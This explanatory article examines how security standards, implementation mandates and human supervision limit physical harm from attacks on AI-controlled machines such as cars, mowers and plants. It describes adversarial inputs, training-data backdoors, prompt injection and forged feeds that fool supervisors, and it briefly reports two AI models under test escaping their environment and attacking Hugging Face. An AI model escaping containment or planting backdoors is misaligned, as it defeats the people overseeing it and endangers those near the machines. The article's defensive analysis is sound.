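# Security standards, implementation mandates and human supervision against physical harm from attacks on AI

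## Attacks on AI-controlled machines and the three kinds of measure

Machine learning now controls some cars, garden and warehouse robots, parts of industrial plants, and certain weapons. In these AI-controlled physical systems, the output of a learned model (a program whose behaviour comes from training data rather than hand-written rules) changes what motors, valves, brakes or weapons do. Anyone who can manipulate the model, or the computer it runs on, may be able to injure people from a distance. Regulators, standards bodies and engineers have responded with three kinds of measure. A security standard is a published set of security requirements that an assessor can check a product or organisation against. An implementation mandate is a binding rule on how a company must build or deploy a system, such as a rule that the system must have a separate safety controller or accept only updates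 with a valid digital signature. Human supervision means assigning a particular person to approve, monitor or stop what the system does.

An AI attack, the subject of Marcus Comiter's 2019 proposal for compulsory security rules, is the deliberate manipulation of an AI system to make it malfunction in a way that serves the attacker. In an AI-assisted attack, AI does part of the attacker's work, and the target can be anything. The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* recounts an extreme case from July 2026, in which two OpenAI models under test left their confined environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. By contrast, someone who fools a robot's camera with a printed pattern is carrying out an AI attack, and may need no technology more advanced than a printer.

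Safety also differs from security, which is protection against deliberate interference. The *IEC61508 Guide* defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of physical injury or damage to people's health, whatever the cause. IEC 61508 is the basic international standard for electronic safety systems, published by the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). *Functional safety* (2013), an entry in the IEC's online vocabulary, Electropedia, defines functional safety as the part of safety that depends on units "operating correctly in response to their inputs". By this definition, a brake controller that brakes hard after receiving a false report of an obstacle has operated correctly.

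Engineers grade safety systems by their safety integrity, which IEC (2022) defines as the probability that the system performs its safety function. The dangerous failures that lower this probability are random hardware faults and systematic faults, such as software errors. An attacker chooses the fault and when it occurs, so high safety integrity does not by itself show how well a system will withstand an attack.

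### From sensor to actuator

A self-driving car shows clearly how an attack can lead to injury. *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems* (Choi, Alfeld and Ma, 2026) describes a simplified car whose sensors are cameras, a GPS receiver, engine telemetry, an emergency radio receiver and lidar, which measures distance by laser. Several learned models turn the signals into judgements, such as whether there is a lane marking or an obstacle. A decision function then picks an action based on those judgements and on which of six states the car is in (Stopped, Accelerating, Lane Keeping, Decelerating, Passing or Parking). Some actions only change the internal state, while others send commands to the actuators, the parts that move something, such as the brakes.

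An input attack targets the start of this chain. The attacker alters what a model perceives or reads so that the model gives a wrong output. Altered road signs are the best-known example. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) uses the term "adversarial example" for a modified input that makes a deployed model misclassify or misbehave. The equivalent for language models is prompt injection, which exploits the way an application combines untrusted text with its designer's instructions.

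Poisoning happens earlier, often before the machine leaves the factory. The attacker corrupts the training data or the model itself, sometimes to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger later activates. In NIST's example, an image model gives the attacker's chosen label whenever a square of white pixels appears in the picture. The model can behave normally without the trigger, so a buyer's acceptance tests may not reveal the backdoor.

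An intruder can bypass the model altogether by logging in to the machine's computer and sending commands to the actuators. NIST leaves such attacks to conventional cybersecurity and limits its taxonomy to attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning. Both kinds of attack can injure a person in front of the machine, but a defense against one does not stop the other. A strong password does not keep the model from misreading a sign with a sticker on it, and an attacker with a stolen password can bypass even a model that resists such stickers.

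Yarbo's robot lawnmowers show how easily an attack on an AI model can be confused with an ordinary attack on the machine it controls. In May 2026 the security researcher Andreas Makris, working from Germany, took remote control of a mower in the United States. The OECD's *Hacker Exploits Security Flaws in Yarbo Robot Lawnmowers* (2026), an entry in an international monitor of AI incidents, classes the mowers as AI systems because they navigate autonomously. But Makris could use ordinary security flaws and did not need to deceive a model. According to Malwarebytes' *Yarbo responds to robot flaws that could mow down their owners* (2026), every robot had the same built-in administrator password, remote connections were open, and the messaging system was so weakly protected that access to one device gave access to the whole fleet.

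Attacks on the model itself are less certain to succeed, and Choi and colleagues work out what an attacker with only partial influence would do. In each state the attacker chooses an action to force on the car and succeeds with some probability α. If the attempt fails, the car does what it would have done anyway. The chance that the car moves to a given next state is therefore

α × (1 if the forced action leads there, otherwise 0) + (1 − α) × (the chance that the car would have gone there unprompted).

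A standard optimisation method uses these probabilities to find the attacker's best action in every state. If the attacker wants to stop a car that its makers tuned to be cautious, a single phantom obstacle is enough to make it slow down and then stop. A car tuned to keep traffic flowing drives round the phantom, so the attacker has to fake a blockage across several lanes. The best action can also depend on a weakness in another state. Lane Keeping doesn't use GPS, but if the models that handle GPS data during parking are easy to fool, the attacker's best move in Lane Keeping may be to push the car towards Parking.

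This is unfinished theoretical work. It includes no trial on a vehicle and assumes that the attacker knows the car's whole state diagram. Still, it gives a reason to doubt any assessment that tests each model separately and then adds up the results. It also complicates the idea of a safe state, a condition in which a machine can no longer cause serious harm, such as being stopped or depressurised. The attacker in the example wants the car to stop, and a car stopped in the fast lane of a motorway is not safe.

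### What makes an outcome catastrophic

Most malfunctions hurt nobody. The worst harm a malfunction can cause depends less on the model than on what the model is connected to. A press or a pressurised vessel holds stored energy, and a chemical plant holds toxic material. A weapon is designed to do harm, so an attacker only has to change where or when it does so.

Industrial plants run on operational technology (OT), the computers, controllers and networks that monitor and drive physical processes. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) lists ways an OT incident can endanger life. Someone may change commands or alarm thresholds without authorization, interfere with safety systems, or send operators false information to hide a change or provoke them into a harmful action. The ILO Encyclopaedia, the International Labour Organization's reference work on occupational health,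 describes how a loss of control can lead to a runaway process and then to fire or a toxic release. It also describes faults in protection systems that go undetected until the system is needed, such as a failed input card in an emergency shutdown system.

An attack can be dangerous because of the number of machines it reaches, as well as the energy they store. One hijacked mower threatens whoever is on the lawn, but Information Age's *hacker hijacks robotic lawnmowers across the world* reports that Makris could reach over 11,000. Owners could not protect themselves by changing their passwords, because the next firmware update reset them. A single flaw shared by a whole fleet can let an attacker cause the same accident in thousands of gardens on the same afternoon.

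### The step that each measure interrupts

Security standards act on the first step by making compromise harder. They can do a lot against ordinary intrusion, and a basic rule requiring a different password for each device would have removed one of Yarbo's worst faults. They are less promising against attacks on the model. NIST notes that widely used learning algorithms lack the kind of security proofs that modern cryptography often has, and that developers adopt most defences because they seem to work in practice. New attack techniques may defeat these defences. Models are also harder to patch. Hoffmann (2025) notes in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a study of incident reports for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, that an effective patch for a known weakness in a model may not exist or may reduce performance too much.

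She advises assuming that attackers can and will compromise parts of the system, and not basing any essential decision on a single input. Implementation mandates apply that assumption by requiring designs that limit the harm if the model goes wrong. The clearest example is an independent safety layer, a separate and simpler system that forces a safe state whatever the main controller commands. A relief valve that opens at a fixed pressure works the same way whether an adversarial image, a backdoor or a stolen password caused the pressure to rise. But a safety layer protects only against the hazards its designers had in mind. A device that caps the speed of a robot arm does not stop the arm from moving at a permitted speed towards the wrong object.

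Human supervision is meant to catch attacks that get past both security standards and implementation mandates, but it needs time. *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Hatami, Pham and colleagues, 2026) mentions protection relays in electricity grids that work on a four-millisecond cycle, too fast for anyone to approve each action. Even when there is time, people tend to defer to machines, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Hoffmann describes an English test for immigrants to the United Kingdom in which voice-recognition software checked for hired stand-ins. Over three years, the software flagged 97% of the recordings. Two members of staff had to agree before a result counted as invalid, and they still invalidated more than half of the flagged tests. The software put nobody in physical danger, but people propose the same kind of two-person approval rule for dangerous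 machines.

### A worked example, and common-cause failure

A calculation with invented figures shows how the three measures combine. Suppose that attackers make 100 attempts a year on a group of machines, and that with good security only 10% of attempts corrupt a model's output. The safety layer lets through 5% of the resulting dangerous commands, and the supervisor misses 20% of those. The result is 100 × 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.1 harmful events a year, or one every ten years on average.

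The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently, meaning that an attack that gets past the safety layer is no more likely than any other attack to get past the supervisor. Suppose that a quarter of the compromises defeat both layers at once.

| Invented figures, per year | Layers fail independently | A quarter of compromises defeat both layers |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 100 | 100 |
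| Compromises of the model's output (10%) | 10 | 10 |
| Compromises that defeat both layers together | 0 | 2.5 |
| Compromises that meet the layers separately | 10 | 7.5 |
| Dangerous commands that pass the safety layer (5%) | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Commands that the supervisor also misses (20%) | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| Harmful events | 0.1 | about 2.6 |

The rate has risen about 26-fold, to one event about every five months, although neither layer has become worse at its own task. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event defeats several protections that they had counted as independent. Even if only one compromise in a hundred defeats both layers, the yearly rate doubles, from 0.1 to about 0.2.

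It also changes which improvements are worth making. A supervisor who never missed anything would reduce the total in the right-hand column only from 2.6 to 2.5. Halving the number of compromises would halve the total. Cutting the shared failures from a quarter to a twentieth, for example by giving the safety layer its own sensors and keeping it off the network, would reduce the total to about 0.6.

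Protections on real machines often share a weakness. The Yarbo mower had an emergency stop, but Futurism's *Hacker Takes Over Robot Lawnmower, Runs Over Innocent Man* relays Makris's warning that after someone pressed the button, an intruder could switch the mower back on by sending another command. The stop and the attack used the same channel. In 2017 the Triton malware attacked a plant's safety controllers directly. Human supervisors can share a weakness with the machine too. Hatami and colleagues warn that forged sensor data may hide a real fault from automated checks, while a faked video feed or a cloned voice persuades the operator to authorise something unsafe. A supervisor who watches the same falsified camera feed as the machine does not add a second layer of protection.

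Even the second column is probably too optimistic, because it treats attempts as independent. Attackers learn from earlier attempts, and a method that has worked once will tend to work again on every identical machine until someone fixes the flaw.

### The incident record

Nobody can yet replace the invented figures with measured ones. Researchers have carried out many laboratory attacks. Hoffmann cites experiments in which flaws in Tesla's Autopilot could make a car accelerate or veer into the oncoming lane. 24 Kanal's *Інженери змогли обманути робота так, щоб той відрізав пальці користувача* reports that in 2026 a robot with a backdoored language model reached for a plastic hand when it should have cut an apple. Hoffmann found that most of the attacks on AI systems recorded in the AI Incident Database, a public collection that had passed 1,200 entries by October 2025, took place in experiments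 and did no real-world harm. Errors and malfunctions were far more common, playing a part in 89 of the 200 incidents she drew at random.

Conventional cyberattacks, by contrast, have broken machinery. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz while showing the operators recordings of normal readings. The attack did not involve deceiving a learned model, but it showed that an intruder can use the same piece of code to destroy equipment and hide the damage from human supervisors.

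As of early October 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a person being hurt by an attack on a machine's AI. This year's news reports have covered demonstrations and accidents. A hacked Yarbo mower weighing about 200 pounds came close to injuring a reporter when it climbed onto his chest after he had volunteered to lie in its path. Futurism confirms that he was unharmed, and the hack was an ordinary intrusion rather than an attack on the mower's AI.

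That absence is only partly reassuring. The database relies on journalists, and Hoffmann warns that its mix of incidents may not match what happens in the world. An attack could also easily be recorded as a malfunction, because a car that misreads a doctored sign and crashes looks much like a car that misreads a clean one. Hoffmann wants mandatory incident reports that include details of the AI system involved. For machines that can injure people, those details would have to include what the sensors recorded just before the failure, or investigators would have little chance of telling an attack from a malfunction.

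## The 2019 proposal for mandatory AI security compliance

In *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, a report for Harvard's Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs, Comiter (2019) proposed that US regulators make AI security rules compulsory wherever an attack could seriously harm the public. He modeled the proposal on PCI DSS, the security standard that the payment card industry requires businesses to follow if they handle card payments. He wanted the rules to make attacks harder to carry out and less damaging when they succeeded, but did not expect them to make AI systems impossible to attack.

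The proposal rests on a contrast with ordinary software. Most software vulnerabilities come from a programmer's or user's mistake, which the maker can correct once someone finds it, but a learned model can be vulnerable even when nobody has made one. It learns patterns from a finite set of examples, and an attacker can invent endless variations they don't cover. The training data is also the model's only source of information, which is why poisoning that data works. And because nobody fully understands what a large neural network has learned, its operators may struggle to tell whether it is under attack or just performing badly.

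Comiter's favourite example is that a few pieces of tape can make a self-driving car treat a stop sign as a green light. The experiment he cites, which Kevin Eykholt and colleagues published in 2018, had a less dramatic result. Stickers made an image classifier label a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign. This is still alarming, but the experiment tested a classifier and not a complete car.

He thought conventional cybersecurity could still help against such attacks, because someone who steals a model or the data behind it can work out how to fool the model much more easily than someone who has to guess. Much of his programme therefore aims to protect those files.

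### Planning, implementation and mitigation

In the planning stage, an organisation decides whether to use AI and checks its data. It considers whether an adversary knew about the data collection, could have manipulated what the collectors recorded, or could have interfered with the cleaning and labelling. For critical systems, Comiter wanted organisations to stop sharing data by default. He acknowledged that this would go against US government policy, which encouraged agencies to share datasets.

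The implementation stage covers building and running the system. Organisations should protect datasets and models as carefully as they protect passwords, with encryption and restricted access. They should also watch for people using the system to rehearse an attack. This can be hard to spot because a user who submits the same image to a content filter a hundred times may be a developer running tests or an attacker trying out ways to disguise it.

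Mitigation means preparing for attacks that succeed. Comiter suggested that police should treat suspicious graffiti on a road sign as more urgent than a broken traffic light, because human drivers cope fairly well with a broken light but a driverless car may go straight past a sign it can't recognise. He also wanted every operator to keep a map of which systems use the same data or models, so that if someone compromises one system, the operator can see immediately which others are at risk. Such a map would be particularly useful for fleets of identical machines such as Yarbo's.

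The reliance on secrecy is less convincing, and some of Comiter's own examples count against it. He describes a military system that identifies enemy aircraft by their radar signatures. Even if the military protects its data perfectly, the enemy can build a similar dataset from its own aircraft. Similarly, anyone who wants to study the model in a self-driving car can buy the car. Secrecy also hinders people who look for flaws in order to report them, including outsiders like Makris, who exposed the problems with Yarbo's mowers.

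### The AI suitability test

Whether to use AI depends on five questions, which Comiter calls an AI suitability test. The table applies them to an imaginary waterworks that wants a learned model to set the chlorine dose from sensor readings of the water's flow, temperature, cloudiness and organic content.

| Question | Possible answer for the waterworks |
|---|---|
| Value: what does the AI add? | Steadier chlorine levels and less wasted chemical when the river water changes quickly |
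| Ease of attack: how easily could an adversary attack it? | Fairly hard from outside, but much easier for someone who can falsify sensor readings or alter the records used for training |
| Damage: what harm would an attack do? | Too little chlorine could leave dangerous germs in a whole town's water, and far too much could poison people |
| Opportunity cost: what does the operator lose without the AI? | Some money and staff time, but the water remains safe |
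| Alternatives: can something other than AI do the job? | Yes: a conventional controller can dose according to flow and correct itself using a chlorine sensor downstream |

The test determines the level of AI use, which can be full autonomy, a mixture of AI and human control with more or less oversight, or no AI. At this waterworks, the damage could be severe and there is a good alternative, so full autonomy would be hard to justify. As a sensible compromise, the model could recommend a dose, which the conventional controller would apply only if it fell within a fixed range. An operator would have to approve any dose outside that range.

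Comiter reaches a different conclusion in his own example, a social network that uses AI to filter extremist content. He judges AI suitable there, even though it is easy to attack, because no other method can handle the volume of posts and an attack that disables the filter leaves the network no worse off than if it had never had one. An attack on the waterworks could leave people much worse off than if the operator had never installed AI. This comparison with having no AI is probably the most useful part of the test for anyone responsible for a dangerous machine.

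The test has two weaknesses. Comiter gives no method for weighing the five answers, so two honest assessors could reach opposite conclusions. He also treats how much AI to use as the main decision, but the damage from an attack depends just as much on the equipment around the AI. If the chlorine pump can't deliver more than twice the normal dose, no attack on the model can cause a massive overdose. The pump limit doesn't prevent underdosing, so the plant would also need a separate chlorine sensor that closes the outlet when the level drops. Closing the outlet for long would leave hospitals and fire hydrants without water. An assessor therefore has to examine the whole installation, including the effects of its safeguards.

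### Enforcement and the costs Comiter conceded

Compliance would be mandatory for government uses of AI and for companies that sell AI to the government, with waivers where an attack would have no effect. Elsewhere in the private sector, it would be mandatory only for high-risk uses, including self-driving cars. Comiter preferred to leave the details to the agencies that already oversee each industry, such as the US road safety regulator for cars. The rules would also cover systems already in use, and operators might have to take the most vulnerable ones offline until they had updated them.

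Companies would have to make reasonable efforts to prevent attacks, but not to prevent every one. After an attack, regulators could be more lenient with a company that had carried out its suitability test in good faith. This is fair because nobody can fully solve the problem, but it also gives companies a reason to produce a lot of paperwork. Since companies would mostly assess themselves, a regulator would need the expertise to tell a careful assessment from one that is only well presented.

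Comiter acknowledged several drawbacks. Researchers often check whether an AI system is fair by examining its data and model, but his rules would keep both secret, so he suggested giving a trusted outside auditor access. One set of rules would not suit both small startups and large corporations, so regulators would have to adapt them to each industry. He saw the rapid pace of technological change as a reason to concentrate on the most dangerous uses. He also expected companies to complain about the burden or deny that their products were high-risk. He did not propose a way to measure whether the programme was working.

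### How well models can resist attack

Comiter's argument depends on his claim that nobody can simply fix the models. Researchers have since put a lot of work into making models more robust, and they have a precise definition of what that means. Suppose that a model f gives an input x its correct label y. The model is robust at x, up to a limit ε, if

f(x + δ) = y for every change δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

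For an image, x is the list of numbers giving the colours of the pixels, δ is the list of changes the attacker makes to them, and ‖δ‖∞ is the size of the largest change. So the attacker may alter the whole picture, but no colour value by more than ε. A model's robust accuracy is the percentage of test images that it labels correctly both unaltered and under every permitted change.

The best-known test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories, such as cats and lorries. CIFAR-100 is a harder collection with 100 categories. In the CIFAR-10 test, colour values run from 0 to 255 and the attacker may change each by up to 8, which people barely notice. Nobody can try every change, so testers use AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and count the images the model still classifies correctly. These are some of the results on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, as of April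 2026.

| Model and test images | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended model, CIFAR-10 | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Top-ranked defended model, CIFAR-10 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Model from 2020 with a mathematical guarantee, CIFAR-10 | 44.73% | 32.64% (32.24% proven) |
| Top-ranked defended model, CIFAR-100 | 75.22% | 42.66% |

Defences clearly help. An influential method from 2018 scores 44.04% on CIFAR-10, nearly 30 points below the current leader. But the leader, published in 2024, still fails on more than a quarter of the images, even though they are tiny and the permitted changes are very small. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still listed it in first place. So Comiter's claim has held up for seven years, provided that "cannot be fixed" still allows for improvement.

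Robust accuracy can also fall without any change to the model. AutoAttack gives an upper limit on robust accuracy, since a better attack may succeed where its four attacks failed. One defended model on the leaderboard scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but a more specialised attack reduced that to 73.10%. Another fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. A certificate based on today's attacks could be out of date within months. The model in the table with a mathematical guarantee does not have this problem, but it gets more than half of ordinary images wrong.

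Robust models are usually less accurate on ordinary inputs too. The table shows a loss of only about one percentage point because the undefended model in it is not very good. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 defended models with stronger undefended ones. The best undefended model gets 99.5% on CIFAR-10, and the leading defended model makes more than twelve times as many mistakes on ordinary pictures. Some of that gap comes from differences in design. When Bunzel compared each defended model with an undefended model of the same or a similar design, the average loss was between 3.5 and 17.5 percentage points, depending on the test. About half the models had no exact match, but exact matches alone gave a comparable range of 4 to 14 points.

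A security standard therefore can't just require a model that resists attack. If the pass mark were close to 100%, no useful image model would pass. With a lower mark, a carmaker might have to accept more misread signs on ordinary journeys to get fewer under attack. Passing would also prove little about the attacks that worry people most. A sticker, for example, falls outside the definition because it changes part of a picture by far more than 8 out of 255. Regulators could still require manufacturers to publish their test results and repeat the tests as attacks improve. To prevent injuries, though, they would have to rely mainly on controlling access to the system and limiting what the model can do.

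### What standards bodies did next

Later standards have mostly followed this approach. In April 2025 ETSI, a European standards body, published TS 104 223, a baseline for AI security. The baseline has since become a full European Standard, EN 304 223, announced in January 2026. Its 13 principles cover the life of an AI system from design to disposal, and many resemble Comiter's proposals. Under the standard, developers should assess threats, track and protect their data and models, monitor the system's behaviour and plan for incidents. They should also design systems so that people can oversee them. A developer can do all this without reaching any particular level of robust accuracy.

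NIST has mainly produced voluntary guidance. In August 2025 it announced plans to adapt its general catalogue of security controls to AI systems, and in December 2025 it released a preliminary draft of a cybersecurity profile for AI. The draft treats protecting AI systems separately from defending against attackers who use AI, which matches the distinction between AI attacks and AI-assisted attacks. Compulsory rules have come mostly from product law, such as the European Union's AI Act and UN Regulation 155 on the cybersecurity of cars.

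An organisation can also obtain certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Certification covers the organisation's management, not the machine. Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2026), in *CEDAR-42001*, illustrate the difference with an invented operator of autonomous vehicles. In their simulated audit, 89.9% of the entries met the standard. They then checked whether each practice was mature enough for the risk involved, for example whether anyone monitored it and connected it to the vehicle's technical parts. Only 34.3% of the entries that met the standard also reached their "high assurance" category. Under other reasonable scoring rules, this figure ranged from 22.4% to 46.2%. Because the operator is fictional, the results show only how large the difference could be at real companies.

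*Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025) is a harsher assessment, and it examines the wording of real documents. Five researchers read line by line through NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, an AI toolkit from Britain's data protection regulator and the European Commission's checklist for trustworthy AI, looking for any recommendation that could weaken security if followed as written. They rated each problem by probability and severity. Four industry experts reviewed a selection, and the researchers dropped problems that fewer than three of the four accepted. They ended up with 136 problems, including vague phrases such as "acceptable limits" and missing instructions for dealing with outside suppliers.

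The paper claims that the NIST framework leaves 69% of the identified risks unaddressed and that the British toolkit leaves 80% of its high-risk problems unresolved. These figures are not reliable. The paper defines such a gap as the share of identified problems that the researchers rated as high or extremely high risk. Their own counts give 63% for both the British toolkit (19 of 30) and NIST (49 of 78), but the paper gives the NIST figure as 69% in one place and 56% in another. Even a correct percentage would not measure unaddressed risk, because the researchers counted only the passages they objected to and not the risks that the documents handle well.

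*Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* also acknowledges that the ratings are subjective, that the expert panel was small and that the researchers may have missed problems. Two of the three documents were never meant to be security standards. The examples of vague wording are still useful, since an inspector can't enforce "acceptable limits" that nobody has defined.

### Ways to make companies comply

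A well-written standard also needs someone to enforce it. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, examined seven American compliance regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It concluded that a regime needs a capable organisation in charge, clear requirements, and ways to check and enforce compliance. If any of these is weak, fewer companies comply. The study then compared four ways of improving security at companies that develop the most advanced AI models.

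| Approach | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by the government | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for companies that sell to the government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by the industry | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

The ratings are the researchers' judgements about hypothetical schemes for companies that need to protect their models from theft and misuse, and a robot manufacturer has different problems. But the four requirements for a good regime also apply to Comiter's programme. He specified what companies should do and named several agencies that could take charge. He was much vaguer about checking and enforcement. He mentioned audits without saying who would carry them out or how often, and he left penalties to regulators.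 By contrast, the government-enforced scheme that Mitch and colleagues describe includes inspections, attempted break-ins by government testers, whistleblower protection and the power to suspend a company's operations.

### Whether compliance prevents breaches

The payment card standard should provide good evidence because it dates from 2004 and applies to a vast number of businesses, but the best-known cases are discouraging. Hackers stole about 130 million card numbers from Heartland Payment Systems in 2008, after it had passed its assessment. The American retailer Target passed in September 2013, and around two months later attackers began stealing details of some 40 million cards from its tills.

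Supporters of the standard reply that a company can pass its annual assessment and then let its security slip. In 2009 a senior executive at Visa said that no company had yet been found compliant at the time of its breach. This may be true, but judging compliance after a breach makes it very hard to test whether the standard works. Investigators who search a company's systems after a breach will nearly always find some requirement that it failed to meet. If any such failure counts as non-compliance, almost no breached company will count as compliant, even if the standard does little to prevent breaches.

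Individual breaches can't show whether the standard works, because nobody reports the attacks it prevented. Comparing companies that comply with companies that don't is also difficult, because the ones that comply may have more money and better staff. A fairer test would introduce the same rules at different times for similar companies and compare their breaches. Without such evidence, it is reasonable to believe that compliance makes companies adopt basic precautions and that some of these stop some attacks, but nobody has convincingly shown how many attacks they stop.

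The comparison with payment cards is also less favourable to AI than Comiter suggests. The card standard mostly requires measures that security specialists understand well, such as encryption and restricted access. These help keep intruders out but do very little against input attacks. Banks also find out about fraud quickly, because customers report payments they didn't make. Attacks on AI-controlled machines are rare and easy to mistake for malfunctions, so a regulator could wait years to learn whether a rule was working.

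Waiting for proof is risky too. A pedestrian hit by a hijacked robot had no say in how the manufacturer secured it, and a buyer can't inspect the model inside. Manufacturers save money by skimping on security, while other people bear much of the risk. A legal ban on shared passwords like Yarbo's would cost little and wouldn't require solving any open problem in machine learning.

The objections to mandates are strongest when the requirements are expensive or vague. Large companies can afford consultants to interpret a phrase like "appropriate measures", but small ones may give up on the product. Detailed rules can also force companies to keep using a defence after attackers have learned to defeat it. The best precautions to mandate are therefore ones that an inspector can check and that still work when the model fails. At the waterworks, an inspector can switch off the AI, measure the most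 chlorine the pump can deliver, and see whether the outlet closes when the level drops. A rule that the model must be "robust" is harder to check, and the operator might decide because of it that the pump no longer needs a limit.

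## Cybersecurity approval for cars under UN Regulation 155

In 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took remote control of a Jeep Cherokee while a journalist was driving it on an elevated freeway in St. Louis. They broke in over the internet through the car's entertainment system and, as Fortune (2015) reports, turned off the engine while the car was moving. In July, three days after they made the hijack public, Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles. *Jeep Hack* (Matthews, 2015) attributes the recall to government pressure. Tom's Guide's *Chrysler Recalls 1.4 Million Cars for Remote-Hack Fix* adds that the company had already made the repair available without publicizing it.

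FCA's *Important Safety Recall*, a letter to some of those owners, warned that unauthorised access could distract the driver and cause a crash. The company knew of no injuries. According to *FCA Recalls 1.4 Million Cars Over Hacking*, the company also said that a network repair had blocked this particular attack by 23 July, the day before the recall. That repair protected every car at once, while the recall depended on owners taking their cars to a dealer.

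The Jeep attack was an ordinary intrusion that did not involve a learned model, but an intruder in a self-driving car's systems could send the same commands. Carmakers now face the kind of compulsory security rules that Comiter wanted for AI. A forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted Regulation 155 in 2020. Where national law makes it compulsory, a manufacturer can't sell a new car until an official authority has approved the car's cybersecurity.

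### How a car gets approval

Under UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), an authority first checks that the manufacturer has a cybersecurity management system, a set of procedures and responsibilities for finding and reducing the risk of cyberattacks. The system has to cover development, production and the years afterwards, until the last car of that type has left the road. It also has to cover suppliers, because only vehicle manufacturers can apply for approval. If the authority is satisfied, it issues a certificate that lasts for up to three years. It can check the manufacturer again at any time.

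The manufacturer then analyses each vehicle type, a group of vehicles with the same model designation and essentially the same electronics and external connections. It identifies the critical parts and assesses the risks to them, including risks that arise when parts interact with each other or with outside systems. An annex lists seven groups of threats that every manufacturer must consider. These threats include break-ins at the company's servers, forged software updates, infected USB sticks and leftover developer passwords. The annex also lists countermeasures, and the manufacturer must use those relevant to the risks it has found, or something better if a listed measure isn't good enough.

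Several entries describe the sort of weakness that exposed the Jeep, such as unnecessary open internet ports and ways round the barriers between parts of a car's network. A car must verify the authenticity of messages from outside, but the annex states only that measures to detect malicious messages on the car's internal network "should be considered". An intruder in the entertainment system would use that network to reach the engine.

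Before approval, the manufacturer tests its countermeasures. The authority then checks the documents and tests a sample vehicle, alone or with the manufacturer, focusing on the risks that the manufacturer's assessment rated as high. It must refuse approval if the manufacturer ignored listed threats, left known risks untreated or did too little testing. This is a much firmer check than a management certificate alone because it includes examining an actual car. Its weakness is that the authority may never test for a risk that the manufacturer underrated.

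Once the cars are on the road, the manufacturer has to keep monitoring them. At least once a year, it must report new attacks to the authority and confirm that its countermeasures still work. If the report or the response is inadequate, the authority can withdraw the company's certificate, and its cars can then lose their approval. Manufacturers must deal with serious threats within a "reasonable timeframe", but the regulation doesn't define one. This matters for a flaw like the Jeep's, which put more than a million cars at risk from the day someone discovered it.

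Nearly all the listed countermeasures either keep attackers out or help the manufacturer detect them. None requires an independent safety layer that limits what a hijacked car can do, so the regulation mainly addresses the break-in, the first step from attack to injury.

### Working through one threat

Regulation 155 mentions the standard ISO/SAE 21434 only in a footnote, as an example of the knowledge inspectors should have. But manufacturers widely use the standard to meet the regulation, according to *UN R155 compliance*, a guide from the car security company VicOne. *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026) explains the standard's main concepts. The standard sets out how to analyse risk without prescribing particular technical solutions.

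The analysis starts with a damage scenario, which is an adverse consequence for a road user that involves the vehicle or one of its functions. For example, a car's engine cuts out on a motorway and a lorry hits the car from behind. The engineers rate the impact of each scenario as severe, major, moderate or negligible, and they rate this one severe because it could kill someone.

Next they describe a threat scenario that would cause the damage, in this case an attacker sending the engine a false command to shut down. They then look for attack paths. One leads from the mobile network through the entertainment system to the car's internal network. Another starts with a device plugged into the diagnostic socket. For each path, the engineers estimate how feasible the attack is, usually based on the time, skill, inside knowledge and equipment it would take.

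Impact and feasibility together give a risk value from 1 (lowest) to 5. A company can choose how to combine them, and this is a typical table.

| Impact | Very low feasibility | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Major | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Moderate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Negligible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the engineers judge an attack through the mobile network highly feasible, the risk is 5 and they have to address it. They might close the open port and put a gateway between the two networks that lets through only a short list of harmless messages. If that reduces the feasibility to low, the risk falls to 3. The impact remains severe because the engine can still cut out if someone defeats the gateway. The company then has to decide whether to accept this risk and record its reasons in a cybersecurity case, a structured argument that the car is secure enough.

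The arithmetic is simple, but feasibility is hard to judge. Two specialists needed months to find a way into the Jeep, which suggests a low rating. But they could then repeat the attack remotely on other cars with the same system, which suggests a high one. One competent team could therefore rate the flaw 3 and another 5. The authority needs enough expertise to challenge the lower figure.

### Software updates

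A gateway that is secure when a car goes on sale may not be secure ten years later, so manufacturers need a way to update the software in cars they have already sold. UN Regulation 156 covers these updates. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, guidance from the Vehicle Certification Agency, the British approval authority, describes an audit similar to the one in Regulation 155 and names ISO 24089 as the closest engineering standard. The manufacturer must protect updates from tampering and check whether an update affects anything the car's approval depends on. If an update fails halfway through, the car must return to its earlier software or go into a safe state.

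Remote updates would have made the Jeep repair much quicker. They also give attackers an attractive target, since one forged update could reach a whole fleet. The threat list in Regulation 155 therefore includes forged updates, stolen signing keys and attacks that stop a genuine update from arriving.

### Where the rules apply, and the cars they removed

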